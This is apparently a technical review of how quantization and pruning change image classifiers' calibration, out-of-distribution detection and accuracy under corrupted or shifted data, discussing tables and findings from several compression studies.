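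Logit-scale tuning keeps the quantized weights fixed and uses familiar, labelled data to learn a new s, the positive number that multiplies all the logits. A larger s makes the model more confident. The predicted class can't change, because scaling keeps the logits in the same order. In the first version of the study, this tuning brought both kinds of model much closer to good calibration. It removed the overconfidence that QAT had added, as well as overconfidence that was there before quantization.

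Tuning the scale can still change detection. Suppose the top logit for a familiar image is 1 above the second and far above the rest, while the top logit for an unfamiliar image is 3 above each of ten others. MSP is 0.73 for the familiar image and 0.67 for the unfamiliar one. If tuning doubles s, the values become 0.88 and 0.98, so the unfamiliar image now has the higher score. An engineer who repairs the calibration of a quantized model should therefore retest detection.

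### Noise, natural shifts and misleading backgrounds

Robustness to drift depended on the type of drift. QAT made CLIP models more accurate on small photographs with added blur and noise, and the revised version reports a relative gain of 8.9% on synthetic noise. It also made the models better at flagging these images as unusual. The two gains need not occur together, because a model whose predictions are less affected by noise might also be worse at detecting it.

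QAT slightly lowered accuracy on more natural changes, including newly collected ImageNet photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and images chosen because classifiers find them hard. *Recti-Q* (2026) and *Quantization Meets OOD* (2025) also found that quantized models can lose accuracy under drift.

The researchers also tested whether quantized models rely more on misleading backgrounds. They used photographs of animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear in a jungle.

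| CLIP model | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT, full precision | 83.1% | 66.4% | 16.7 points |
| WIT after QAT | 82.5% | 64.6% | 17.9 points |
| LAION, full precision | 84.0% | 60.9% | 23.1 points |
| LAION after QAT | 82.5% | 57.7% | 24.8 points |

Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models rely more on backgrounds. However, the gap grew by only 1.2 and 1.7 points in the two models, which is small compared with the gap before quantization.

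### Does quantization act as a filter?

Bouguerra and colleagues argue that quantization filters out fine detail. A model that relies less on detail should be less disturbed by noise, but also worse at recognizing sketches or telling an animal from its background. If they are right, this filtering explains both the gains and the losses.

The revised version supports this account with the singular values of the model's internal matrices and the ratio of signal to quantization noise. Rounding error behaves roughly like random noise, which has about the same strength in every singular direction. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, and the noise strength is 0.5 in each direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is 26 decibels in the strongest direction, 20 in the next, 6 in the third and 0 in the weakest, where signal and noise are equally strong. A network subject to this noise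 performs best when it relies on the strong directions.

This resembles SeTAR's truncation of singular values, which also slightly improved detection. But truncation removes the weak directions, while rounding leaves them in place and makes them unreliable. That could explain why QAT has done better than PTQ. The network still uses the corrupted directions after PTQ, but during QAT it can learn to depend on them less.

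The first version of the study used a different kind of evidence. It treated the features of the image patches as a grid and split them into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies represent broad patterns and high frequencies represent fine detail. In a ViT-B/32 at 6 bits, PTQ strongly suppressed the high frequencies and QAT partly restored them. The researchers measured the damage at each frequency (u, v) with the relative spectral error:

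RSE(u, v) = |S_quant(u, v) − S_full(u, v)| / S_full(u, v).

Relative error favours the filter account because images and their features usually have less energy at high frequencies. An error of the same size is therefore a larger fraction of a high-frequency component. For example, an error of 1 is 1% of a component of size 100 and 50% of a component of size 2. Suppression of high frequencies in the spectrum itself is better evidence for the filter account than relative error is.

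The 8-bit results fit the account less well. A filter that removes detail should leave most of its error at high frequencies, but in a ViT-L/14, PTQ caused errors mainly at middle frequencies, and QAT replaced them with a small error spread over the whole spectrum. This exception is awkward because the gains are easiest to obtain with 8-bit QAT. The account is also inconsistent about texture. In the explanation of the misleading backgrounds, texture is a coarse feature that survives quantization, but in the frequency analysis, fine texture is among the features that quantization removes.

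The evidence supports a reasonable hypothesis that lower precision acts as a filter in some models at some precisions, removing weak directions or high frequencies. A more direct test would remove the same directions or frequencies from the full-precision model and check whether detection and noise tolerance improve by the same amount.

### The effect of leaving out failed runs

The favourable results in the revised version mainly describe "successful" quantizations, those that lost at most 2% of accuracy, so they don't show what quantization does on average. The 2% limit is still a sensible rule for choosing a model to deploy, because an engineer would discard a quantized model that had become much less accurate.

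Excluding failed runs changes some results substantially. Bouguerra and colleagues' plots show improved detection for ConvNeXt, a convolutional image encoder, only when the failed runs are left out. Among all runs with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, AUROC losses are widespread.

The revised version also reports a correlation of 0.994 between accuracy and detection, but a correlation that high can come almost entirely from failed runs. Suppose half the runs collapse to about 5% accuracy and 50% AUROC, while the other half stay near 65% and 85%. If the two measures vary independently within each half, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the overall correlation is still about 0.99. An engineer could then use accuracy to identify every collapsed model, but not to predict which of the others is best at detection.

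The first version emphasized that detection could hold up or improve while accuracy and calibration got worse. The two findings are compatible if networks that collapse lose accuracy and detection together, but smaller changes in the two are only loosely related. In that case, filtering out low-accuracy runs also removes the worst detectors, which makes quantization look better for detection than it is across all runs.

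### Can the two studies be reconciled?

Bit width and this filter together explain much of the disagreement. Kuang and Wong's W4A4 models all lost at least 11.9 points of accuracy, and their W4A8 models lost between 5.0 and 9.2, so none would count as successful under the 2% rule. Their 6-bit models lost between 1.0 and 1.3 points and would pass. The 4-bit losses and the gains among successful models therefore come mostly from models damaged to different degrees.

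Training after quantization matters as well. Kuang and Wong used only PTQ, while the clearest gains for CLIP came from QAT. However, in the first version of the CLIP study, accuracy collapsed to almost zero at 4 bits under simple forms of QAT. Methods that also learned the quantization range or trained the model to imitate the original avoided this collapse. At 8 bits, accuracy peaked after a short period of training and then fell as the model lost some of what it had learned. With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, accuracy took thousands of steps to recover. Some of the gains from QAT could come from the extra training rather than the lower precision, as with retraining after pruning.

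Pretraining data influence the outcome, but the two studies don't support a common rule. Kuang and Wong found that models with more pretraining data lost more. CLIP models all have very large pretraining sets, yet one lost 17 points of AUROC with MSP and another lost 0.3. Neither CLIP dataset always led to smaller losses. With PTQ, the LAION model lost more than the WIT model for ViT-B/32 but less for the other two encoders. Architecture matters too, since the WIT versions of ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ mainly in image patch size, and only ViT-B/16 had a large loss.

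Both teams used MSP, so the choice of score can't explain the whole disagreement, but it does change the size of the effect. For the WIT version of ViT-L/14, PTQ lowered performance by 9.4 points with MSP and 2.7 with energy, though performance with energy was lower to begin with. The two studies also use different measures, so a 15-point drop in AUPR-out isn't equivalent to a 15-point drop in AUROC.

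### Bayesian networks

Detection can also change sharply while accuracy stays almost the same in Bayesian networks. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, trained a small one on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. To judge an input, the network draws each weight many times from the range it has learned and measures how much the resulting predictions p_n disagree:

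I = H(average of p_n) − average of H(p_n),

where H is the entropy. If two draws give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), I is 0.37, which suggests an unfamiliar input. If both give (0.5, 0.5), I is 0: the draws agree that the digit is ambiguous.

The researchers used quantization-aware training to lower the precision of each weight's stored mean and spread, the weights drawn from them, or both. They left the activations in full precision.

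| What they quantized | Bits | Accuracy | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 97.6% | 84.7% |
| Stored means and spreads | 4 | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Stored means and spreads | 3 | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| Drawn weights | 4 | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| Drawn weights | 3 | 97.3% | 77.9% |
| Both | 4 | 97.3% | 86.4% |
| Both | 3 | 96.8% | 74.7% |

Accuracy varied by about one point and AUROC by more than 18. The 4-bit network with drawn weights was slightly more accurate than the original but 9 points worse at detection. Detection sometimes improved as precision fell, which is a reason for caution about these results. Borras and colleagues note that Bayesian networks are very sensitive to their training settings, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs. Earlier studies they review found that uncertainty in Bayesian networks stayed largely stable under post-training quantization.

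## Do pruned networks lose more accuracy when the data change?

Pruning tends to reduce an image classifier's accuracy more on noisy images than on clean ones. For other kinds of drift, such as blur, a change in brightness or a new camera, the extra loss is often small or absent. A large network that is pruned and fully retrained over several rounds can end up slightly more accurate on corrupted images than the unpruned network.

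### Where dense and pruned networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues compared groups of 30 dense and 30 pruned networks and found that the most common label for some images differed between the groups. They call these images pruning identified exemplars (PIEs). Suppose 16 dense networks label a photograph "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", while the pruned networks split 14 to 16. The photograph is a PIE, even though each label's count differs by only two votes. The definition ignores the true label, so pruned networks don't necessarily get a PIE wrong.

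PIEs tend to be hard to classify. A dense network correctly classified 39.8% of the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. About 44% of the PIEs required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. About 20% of the PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

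The same study tested pruned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. Pruning had gradually removed the networks' smallest weights during training.

| ResNet-50 accuracy | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Relative loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 5.3% |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 7.7% |
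| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 34.6% | 31.8% | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 40.1% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. As a share of the dense network's accuracy, the 90% sparse networks lost more on all twelve corruptions in the detailed results than on ordinary images. But the same drop in percentage points is a larger share when the dense network's accuracy is lower. The pruned networks lost 5.4 percentage points on both brightness and zoom blur, which is 7.7% of the dense network's accuracy for brightness and 14.5% for zoom blur.

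Pruning lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 6.0 percentage points on the nine corruptions other than noise, compared with 4.1 points on ordinary images. A dense network with 72.6% accuracy on ordinary images might well have done no better on these corruptions. On the three kinds of noise, pruning lowered accuracy by 12.6 to 16.9 points, a drop that the lower accuracy on ordinary images is unlikely to explain.

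On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, accuracy at 90% sparsity was 60% lower than the dense network's. This figure is also easy to misread, because accuracy fell only from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct images to 27.

### How much can an engineer prune?

In 2021, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how many weights a network can lose before its accuracy falls. They call this its prune potential. For a given kind of data D, it is

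P(D) = the largest sparsity at which error_pruned(D) − error_dense(D) ≤ δ,

with δ set to half a percentage point. They trained each network, removed some of its weights or filters, retrained it with the original schedule and repeated the process. The table shows their results for pruning by magnitude.

| Network | What they removed | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, shifted images (average) |
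|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

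In the first row, an engineer who tests ResNet20 only on ordinary images would remove 84.9% of its weights and keep 15.1%. Staying within half a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy on shifted images would require keeping 33.3% on average, more than twice as many.

Results for individual corruptions can differ widely from this average. Pruning affected ResNet20's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images in much the same way as on ordinary images. With Gaussian, impulse or shot noise, its prune potential was close to 0%, so even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The potential also fell to 0% when the researchers added enough random noise, although people could still recognize the images easily.

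A potential of 0% doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, however. A network that loses 0.4 points at every sparsity up to 85% has a potential of 85%, while one that loses 0.6 points has a potential of 0%. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also report excess error, the rise in error when the data change:

e = error(shifted data) − error(ordinary data).

If a shift in the data raises a dense network's error from 8% to 28% and a pruned network's from 8.5% to 30.5%, their excess errors are 20 and 22 points, so pruning added 2 points. Averaged over the shifts, pruning ResNet20 added up to about 2 points of excess error when it removed weights and up to about 3 when it removed filters. The added error tended to grow with sparsity.

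On noisy images, the pruned networks still gave the same labels as the dense networks they came from more often than separately trained dense networks did. Similarity to the original network therefore doesn't show that pruning has preserved robustness.

Liebenwein and colleagues advise engineers not to prune at all if the data may shift unexpectedly in use. That is strict given an average loss of a few points of accuracy, but it makes more sense for a device that is likely to receive noisy data.

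### When pruning improves robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods and from starting with too small a network. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kind of photographs with 15 types of corruption.

Their version of ordinary fine-tuning trains a network for 160 epochs, removes all the unwanted weights at once and trains the rest for another 40 epochs. During those 40 epochs, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, stays at the low value it had reached by epoch 160. This method made networks less accurate on corrupted images, as did Hooker and colleagues' gradual pruning.

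Lottery-ticket-style pruning removes weights in rounds, like the iterative magnitude pruning that Cheng and colleagues used to improve detection. After each round, the learning rate returns to its value near the start of training, and the network repeats almost the whole schedule. Thirteen rounds leave about 5% of the weights. Weight rewinding also resets the surviving weights to their early values, while learning-rate rewinding keeps their current values. The study also included edge-popup, which selects a subset of untrained weights.

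| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Weight rewinding | 95% | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Edge-popup, same sparsity in every layer | 80% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Edge-popup, same sparsity in every layer | 95% | 94.0% | 73.1% |

Learning-rate rewinding raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points while removing 95% of the weights. Part of this gain may come from extra training. Its thirteen training rounds total about 2,080 epochs, compared with 160 for the dense network, and each round starts from the weights of the one before. Weight rewinding discards most of each round's training, and it gained only 0.6 points. The dense network was also a different variant of ResNet-18 from the two rewound networks, which makes such small differences harder to interpret.

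A network pruned to 80% sparsity with edge-popup is better evidence that pruned networks can be unusually robust. It was 1.4 points less accurate than the dense network on ordinary images but 3.0 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. The advantage disappeared at 95% sparsity.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested which part of rewinding matters by starting from ordinary fine-tuning and adding the other steps one at a time, always at 95% sparsity. Pruning once and fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 73.7% for the dense network. Returning to the higher learning rate raised the pruned network's accuracy to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. More rounds also mean more training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of gradual pruning from that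 of longer training.

### Why the starting size matters

Liebenwein and colleagues also repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, which is close to learning-rate rewinding, so the choice between rewinding and fine-tuning can't explain the whole disagreement. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the size of the starting network explains the difference, and point out that Liebenwein and colleagues found pruning did more harm to smaller networks.

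The same sparsity leaves more weights in a larger network. At 95% sparsity, a ResNet-18 keeps about 560,000 weights, while a WideResNet-18, which is twice as wide, keeps about 2.2 million. After training with varied images, a WideResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed reached 91.2% accuracy on corrupted images. The dense version reached 89.3% with the same kind of training. A dense ResNet-18, with about six times as many weights as the pruned network, reached 89.2%. As with Lin and colleagues' quantized language models, compressing a larger network may make better use of limited memory than training a small dense one. In practice, the saving depends on hardware that can take advantage of scattered zeros.

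Size doesn't fully explain the difference either. VGG16 and WRN16-8 could both lose 98% of their weights without harm on ordinary images, which suggests that both had a lot of spare capacity. On shifted images, VGG16's prune potential fell by 17 points and WRN16-8's by only 2. An engineer therefore can't tell from accuracy on ordinary images alone which network has enough spare capacity to stay robust.

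Diffenderfer and colleagues also combined six pruned WideResNet-18 networks into an ensemble that used 30% of the memory of one dense WideResNet-18. Half the networks were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and half on images altered in other ways. For each batch of 100 test images, the system compared the batch's frequency pattern with those of the two training sets and used only the networks trained on the closer match. The ensemble reached 92.75% accuracy on corrupted images. This approach works better for a device whose incoming images all have the same defect than for one that receives images with a mixture of defects.

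### Noise, blur and frequency

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, studied when and why pruning helps by sorting corruptions by frequency. Fourier analysis represents an image as a sum of waves, with broad patterns at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. The researchers subtracted each original image x from its corrupted version x′ and measured the strength of each frequency (u, v) in the difference:

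P(u, v) = average over images of |F(x′ − x)(u, v)|²,

where F is the Fourier transform. Changes in brightness, contrast and fog were mostly low-frequency. Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression were in the middle, and Gaussian, impulse and shot noise were high-frequency. These three kinds of noise are also the ones that did the most damage to the pruned networks in Hooker and colleagues' and Liebenwein and colleagues' experiments.

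The team applied the same six pruning methods to three networks trained on CIFAR-10: ResNet18, VGG16 and a simpler network called Conv8. For each method, they plotted accuracy on corrupted images against accuracy on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images often predicted accuracy under low-frequency corruptions well, but this relationship did not hold for several middle- and high-frequency corruptions.

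Edge-popup and biprop, a similar method that produces weights with only two possible values, made networks more robust to high-frequency noise. Among these networks, higher accuracy on clean images sometimes went with lower accuracy on noisy ones. An engineer who chose the sparsity by testing on clean images could therefore pick one of the worse networks for a noisy camera.

Diffenderfer and colleagues got similar results in a separate test, in which they added waves of one frequency at a time to the test images instead of the standard corruptions. In Conv8 at 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it at more frequencies than the other methods did, by up to 10 points.

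To explain these differences, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested several properties of the networks. In one test, they shifted the strengths of an image's frequencies towards those of another image in 100 steps. They preserved the original image's Fourier phases, which contain most of the information about edges and shapes, and recorded the step at which the network's prediction first changed. A robust network should keep the same prediction for more steps, since a person would still recognize the object.

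This measure sometimes predicted which edge-popup and biprop networks were more accurate on corrupted images, but it failed for most high-frequency corruptions. The other measures, including how strongly a network's outputs respond to small pixel changes, also failed for most high-frequency corruptions. The study usefully describes when pruning helps but leaves most of the reason unexplained.

### Who bears the loss?

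The studies so far mostly used artificial corruptions. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, tested a natural change with iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They trained ResNet18 networks on pictures from 243 cameras and tested them on new pictures from those cameras and from 48 others. The collection covers 182 kinds of animal, some with fewer than ten training images and some with more than a thousand.

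They measured performance with the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The macro score is the average over classes, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Overall accuracy can hide losses on rare animals. If a species appears in 20 of 10,000 test images and a network goes from recognizing all 20 to recognizing 10, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

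| Sparsity | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | New as a share of familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 50.1% | 38.5% | 77% |
| 80% | 51.6% | 39.8% | 77% |
| 90% | 50.1% | 38.9% | 78% |
| 95% | 48.2% | 37.2% | 77% |
| 98% | 43.7% | 33.4% | 76% |

Pruning did little harm up to 90% sparsity. Beyond that, performance fell by about the same proportion on both sets of cameras, so pruning didn't make the change of camera more damaging on average. The networks lost their smallest weights gradually during training, much as in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, so the result suggests that the type of drift matters as well as the pruning method.

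Most of the loss was on rare animals. On familiar cameras, the score for animals with 6 to 50 test images fell substantially at 95% and 98% sparsity, while the score for animals with more than 50 stayed nearly constant. On new cameras, both groups lost performance, but the rarer animals lost more. Animals with five or fewer test images had very low scores even with the dense network. For a conservation project looking for a scarce species, a pruned network could be much worse than its overall accuracy suggests.

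Hooker and colleagues found a similar imbalance on ordinary ImageNet images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the overall change would predict. The classes that did worse than average had larger changes than those that did better.

Careful pruning can avoid much of this harm at moderate sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues trained networks to recognize 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the dense network to 91.0% at 90% sparsity. They also measured whether the networks exaggerated links between an attribute and a group, such as men or young people. The exaggeration grew only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity, and more clearly above that. They credit these results to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network rather than pruning each layer separately, as Hooker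 and colleagues had done.

### What data augmentation recovers

Liebenwein and colleagues augmented the training data by applying nine kinds of corruption to the images at random during both training and retraining. ResNet20 could then again lose about 85% of its weights, as it could when they trained and tested it on ordinary images.

Augmentation made accuracy on corruptions left out of training more stable as sparsity increased, but prune potential was still much lower on some of them. The test was also fairly easy because the training and test corruptions were related. For example, the network was trained on impulse and shot noise, then tested on Gaussian and speckle noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect a larger loss on corruptions very different from those in training.

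In Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, data augmentation affected accuracy on corrupted images much more than the choice of pruning method did. They used AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of an image with the original and leaves out alterations that overlap with the test corruptions. AugMix raised a dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. With AugMix, a network pruned to 95% sparsity by learning-rate rewinding reached 89.6%, so pruning's advantage over the dense network shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4.

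Data augmentation can harm robustness to changes it doesn't match. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised the dense network's accuracy on images with that kind of noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered its accuracy on images with altered contrast from 78.2% to 70.6%. An engineer who expects a noisy sensor could use such training to repair the main weakness of pruned networks, but would then need to retest the network on other kinds of drift.

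### Do the findings apply to newer networks?

All five studies appeared between 2019 and 2023 and pruned convolutional networks, which analyse images with small filters. Pruned networks did especially badly on noisy images, both with the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and with the larger ones in ImageNet. The gains from lottery-ticket-style pruning and the frequency results come only from tests on tiny photographs.

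The 2025 and 2026 studies of pruned transformers described earlier don't settle whether these findings still hold. Gabetni and colleagues measured detection, while von Rad and colleagues and Lin and colleagues combined accuracy under drift with other kinds of robustness. The pruned language models also didn't go through anything close to thirteen rounds of full retraining. Even if the benefits of lottery-ticket-style pruning carry over to such models, few engineers could afford the retraining.

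## Do quantized networks lose more accuracy when the data change?

Image classifiers quantized to 8 bits usually lose little accuracy, and not much more on drifted data than on ordinary data. At 4 bits or fewer, a network can keep nearly all its accuracy on ordinary images but lose several percentage points on noisy or low-contrast ones. The loss also depends on the quantization method and on any training at low precision.

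### Pruning, distillation and 8-bit quantization compared

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of compression on Office-31, a dataset of photographs of 31 kinds of office object taken from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The researchers took five ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, trained each on one source and tested it on the other two. They pruned networks by removing the filters with the smallest weights and retraining the rest.

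| Network with 11.2 million weights | Familiar source | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | 91.0% | 68.8% |
| Pruned from ResNet-34 | 89.7% | 62.7% |
| Pruned from ResNet-50 | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| Pruned from ResNet-101 | 90.9% | 51.0% |
| Pruned from ResNet-152 | 89.0% | 41.8% |
| Distilled from ResNet-34 | 93.1% | 70.3% |
| Distilled from ResNet-50 | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| Distilled from ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 69.1% |

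The network pruned from ResNet-152 was 27 points less accurate on new sources than the dense ResNet-18. Neither size nor the two-point difference on the familiar source can explain this. The two-point difference is also uncertain, because the SLR validation set had only about 50 images, so one image was worth two points. Networks pruned to 4.5 million weights differed more on the familiar source. The one pruned from ResNet-18 got 88.3% there and 66.2% on new sources, while those pruned from larger networks got 78% to 80% and 20% to 30%. Part of the gap on new sources is because the networks pruned from larger ones were worse classifiers in general.

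Larger networks lost a larger share of their weights when pruned to the same size, 47% for ResNet-34 and 81% for ResNet-152. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that a heavily pruned large network could outperform a smaller dense one, but they removed individual weights over many rounds. Shen and colleagues removed whole filters and had fewer than 3,000 photographs for retraining.

The distilled networks beat the pruned ones but were hardly better than the dense ResNet-18. They started as ordinary ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, so much of their advantage over the pruned networks may come from keeping that pretraining intact.

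Shen and colleagues used post-training quantization (PTQ) to convert the networks trained on Amazon photographs to 8-bit weights and activations. Averaged over the five ResNets, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on Amazon photographs and 1.2 points on the new sources. Each drop is about 1.7% of the original accuracy on the same data, so the relative loss was no larger on the new sources.

The researchers rank quantization as the most robust of the three methods, and a comparison of models of similar memory size supports this. An 8-bit ResNet-34 takes 20.6 megabytes, and a ResNet-18 pruned to 4.5 million weights takes about 18 megabytes. After training on Amazon photographs, both classified 89% to 90% of Amazon photographs correctly. On webcam photographs, the quantized network was 64.3% accurate and the pruned one 57.4%. On SLR photographs, the quantized network was 67.5% accurate and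 the pruned one 59.6%.

### What happens when apps convert a model?

Engineers often quantize a network with the standard conversion tool for a phone. In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment* (2023), Hu, Guo and colleagues tested two such tools, Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML, on eight networks, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs, wildlife pictures and film reviews. They count 42 shifted test sets, but this total seems to include the four ordinary ones, and one of the other 38 leaves the digits unchanged.

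Conversion to 16 bits usually changed accuracy very little, while the effect of conversion to 8 bits depended on the drift. Across the whole study, accuracy rose in nearly 30% of the comparisons. When Core ML converted ResNet20, a small photograph classifier, to 8 bits, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on ordinary images and 2.0 points on images with zoom blur, but fell by 2.7 points on images with Gaussian noise. The converted network also lost accuracy with the other three kinds of noise. In contrast, Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization-aware training made vision-language models more tolerant of noise but less accurate under natural shifts.

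The converted models also changed many individual answers. An 8-bit version of LeNet1, a tiny digit classifier, disagreed with the original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and 542 of 10,000 foggy ones, although its accuracy in fog rose by 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues report more disagreements on shifted data in 82% of cases. Some counts look odd, however. For one 8-bit photograph classifier, disagreements jump from about 100 to about 700 between two corruptions listed next to each other alphabetically, which may reflect a change in the setup rather than the drift.

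Disagreements were most common where the network's top two classes had similar probabilities. For ResNet20, the gap between those probabilities separated disagreements from other inputs with an AUROC of 94.5%. Retraining on the disagreements didn't reduce their total number, because new ones appeared.

The largest losses were in a DenseNet-121 trained on wildlife pictures. After TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit conversion, it lost 19.0 points on familiar cameras and 10.9 on new ones, while a ResNet50 on the same data lost nothing. Any ordinary accuracy test would reveal this failure.

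### Hidden losses at 4 bits and below

*Recti-Q* reports accuracy losses that a test on ordinary photographs would miss. It rounded the weights to 4 bits and left the activations in full precision. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this rounding lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for ResNet50 and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for three DeiT vision transformers. On severely corrupted photographs, it lowered DeiT-small's accuracy by 5.6 points when the contrast was reduced and by 3.9 to 4.3 points with three kinds of noise.

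They also trained networks on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. Quantization cost DeiT-small no accuracy on familiar styles, but it lost 4.0 points on sketches and 1.2 on paintings. DeiT-tiny lost 1.4 points on cartoons and 1.3 on paintings. ResNet50 lost only 0.04 points on sketches, but its file didn't shrink, so most of its weights probably stayed in full precision and its result is poor evidence that quantization is harmless.

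The paper reports only the worst cases, so the average loss under drift is probably smaller. Still, its results show that the loss can grow quickly as precision falls. The corrupted images in this table have reduced contrast or one of the three kinds of noise.

| DeiT-small weights | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Corrupted images, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.9% | 34.0% | not tested |
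| 4-bit | 78.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3-bit | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2-bit | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Going from 4 bits to 3 cost another 5 points on ordinary images and 17 on corrupted ones.

The correction is a small trainable addition to the last layer. If u is the feature vector and W_q the quantized last layer, the new logits are

z = W_q u + (α/r) · B A u.

A reduces the features to r numbers, B turns these into one adjustment per class, and α scales the adjustments. B starts at zero, so training begins from the quantized network's outputs. The method changes only how the last layer uses the features. Training uses labelled, uncorrupted images, here 5% of ImageNet's training set. The method adds 0.34 megabytes to DeiT-small's 26.2.

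DeiT-small regained 2.7 of the 5.6 accuracy points it had lost on low-contrast images, but at most 0.4 of about 4 points on noisy ones. It regained 1.2 of 4.0 points on sketches and nearly all of its loss on paintings. DeiT-tiny slightly exceeded its full-precision accuracy on cartoons and paintings. A correction that used only the logits did not improve accuracy on sketches, which suggests that the features kept useful information that the logits had lost.

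Some of these gains exceed the accuracy lost to quantization. On images with impulse noise, the correction raised ResNet50's accuracy by 7.4 points, although quantization had lowered it by only 0.15. Training the correction can evidently improve robustness by itself. The researchers didn't add it to a full-precision network, so it's unknown how much of the gains came from repairing quantization damage.

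### Training at low precision

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used quantization-aware training (QAT) to quantize the weights and activations of four ImageNet classifiers at several precisions, then tested them on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, then on corrupted ones, for LSQ, a method that also learns the rounding step.

| Network | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
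|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71.1% / 32.8% | 71.3% / 31.7% | 70.5% / 31.0% | 66.0% / 26.4% |
| ResNet50 | 76.6% / 40.4% | 77.5% / 40.1% | 77.0% / 39.5% | 69.8% / 29.6% |
| RegNetX600M | 73.6% / 35.5% | 73.8% / 35.0% | 72.5% / 33.4% | training failed |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.6% / 33.2% | 72.4% / 32.1% | 70.3% / 29.9% | training failed |

At 8 bits, three of the four networks became slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but all four lost 0.3 to 1.1 points of accuracy on corrupted ones. The 4-bit ResNet50 was also more accurate than the original on ordinary images and less accurate on corrupted ones. Extra training on clean images might explain these losses, though lower accuracy on ordinary images can't. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because it has no full-precision networks that were trained the same way.

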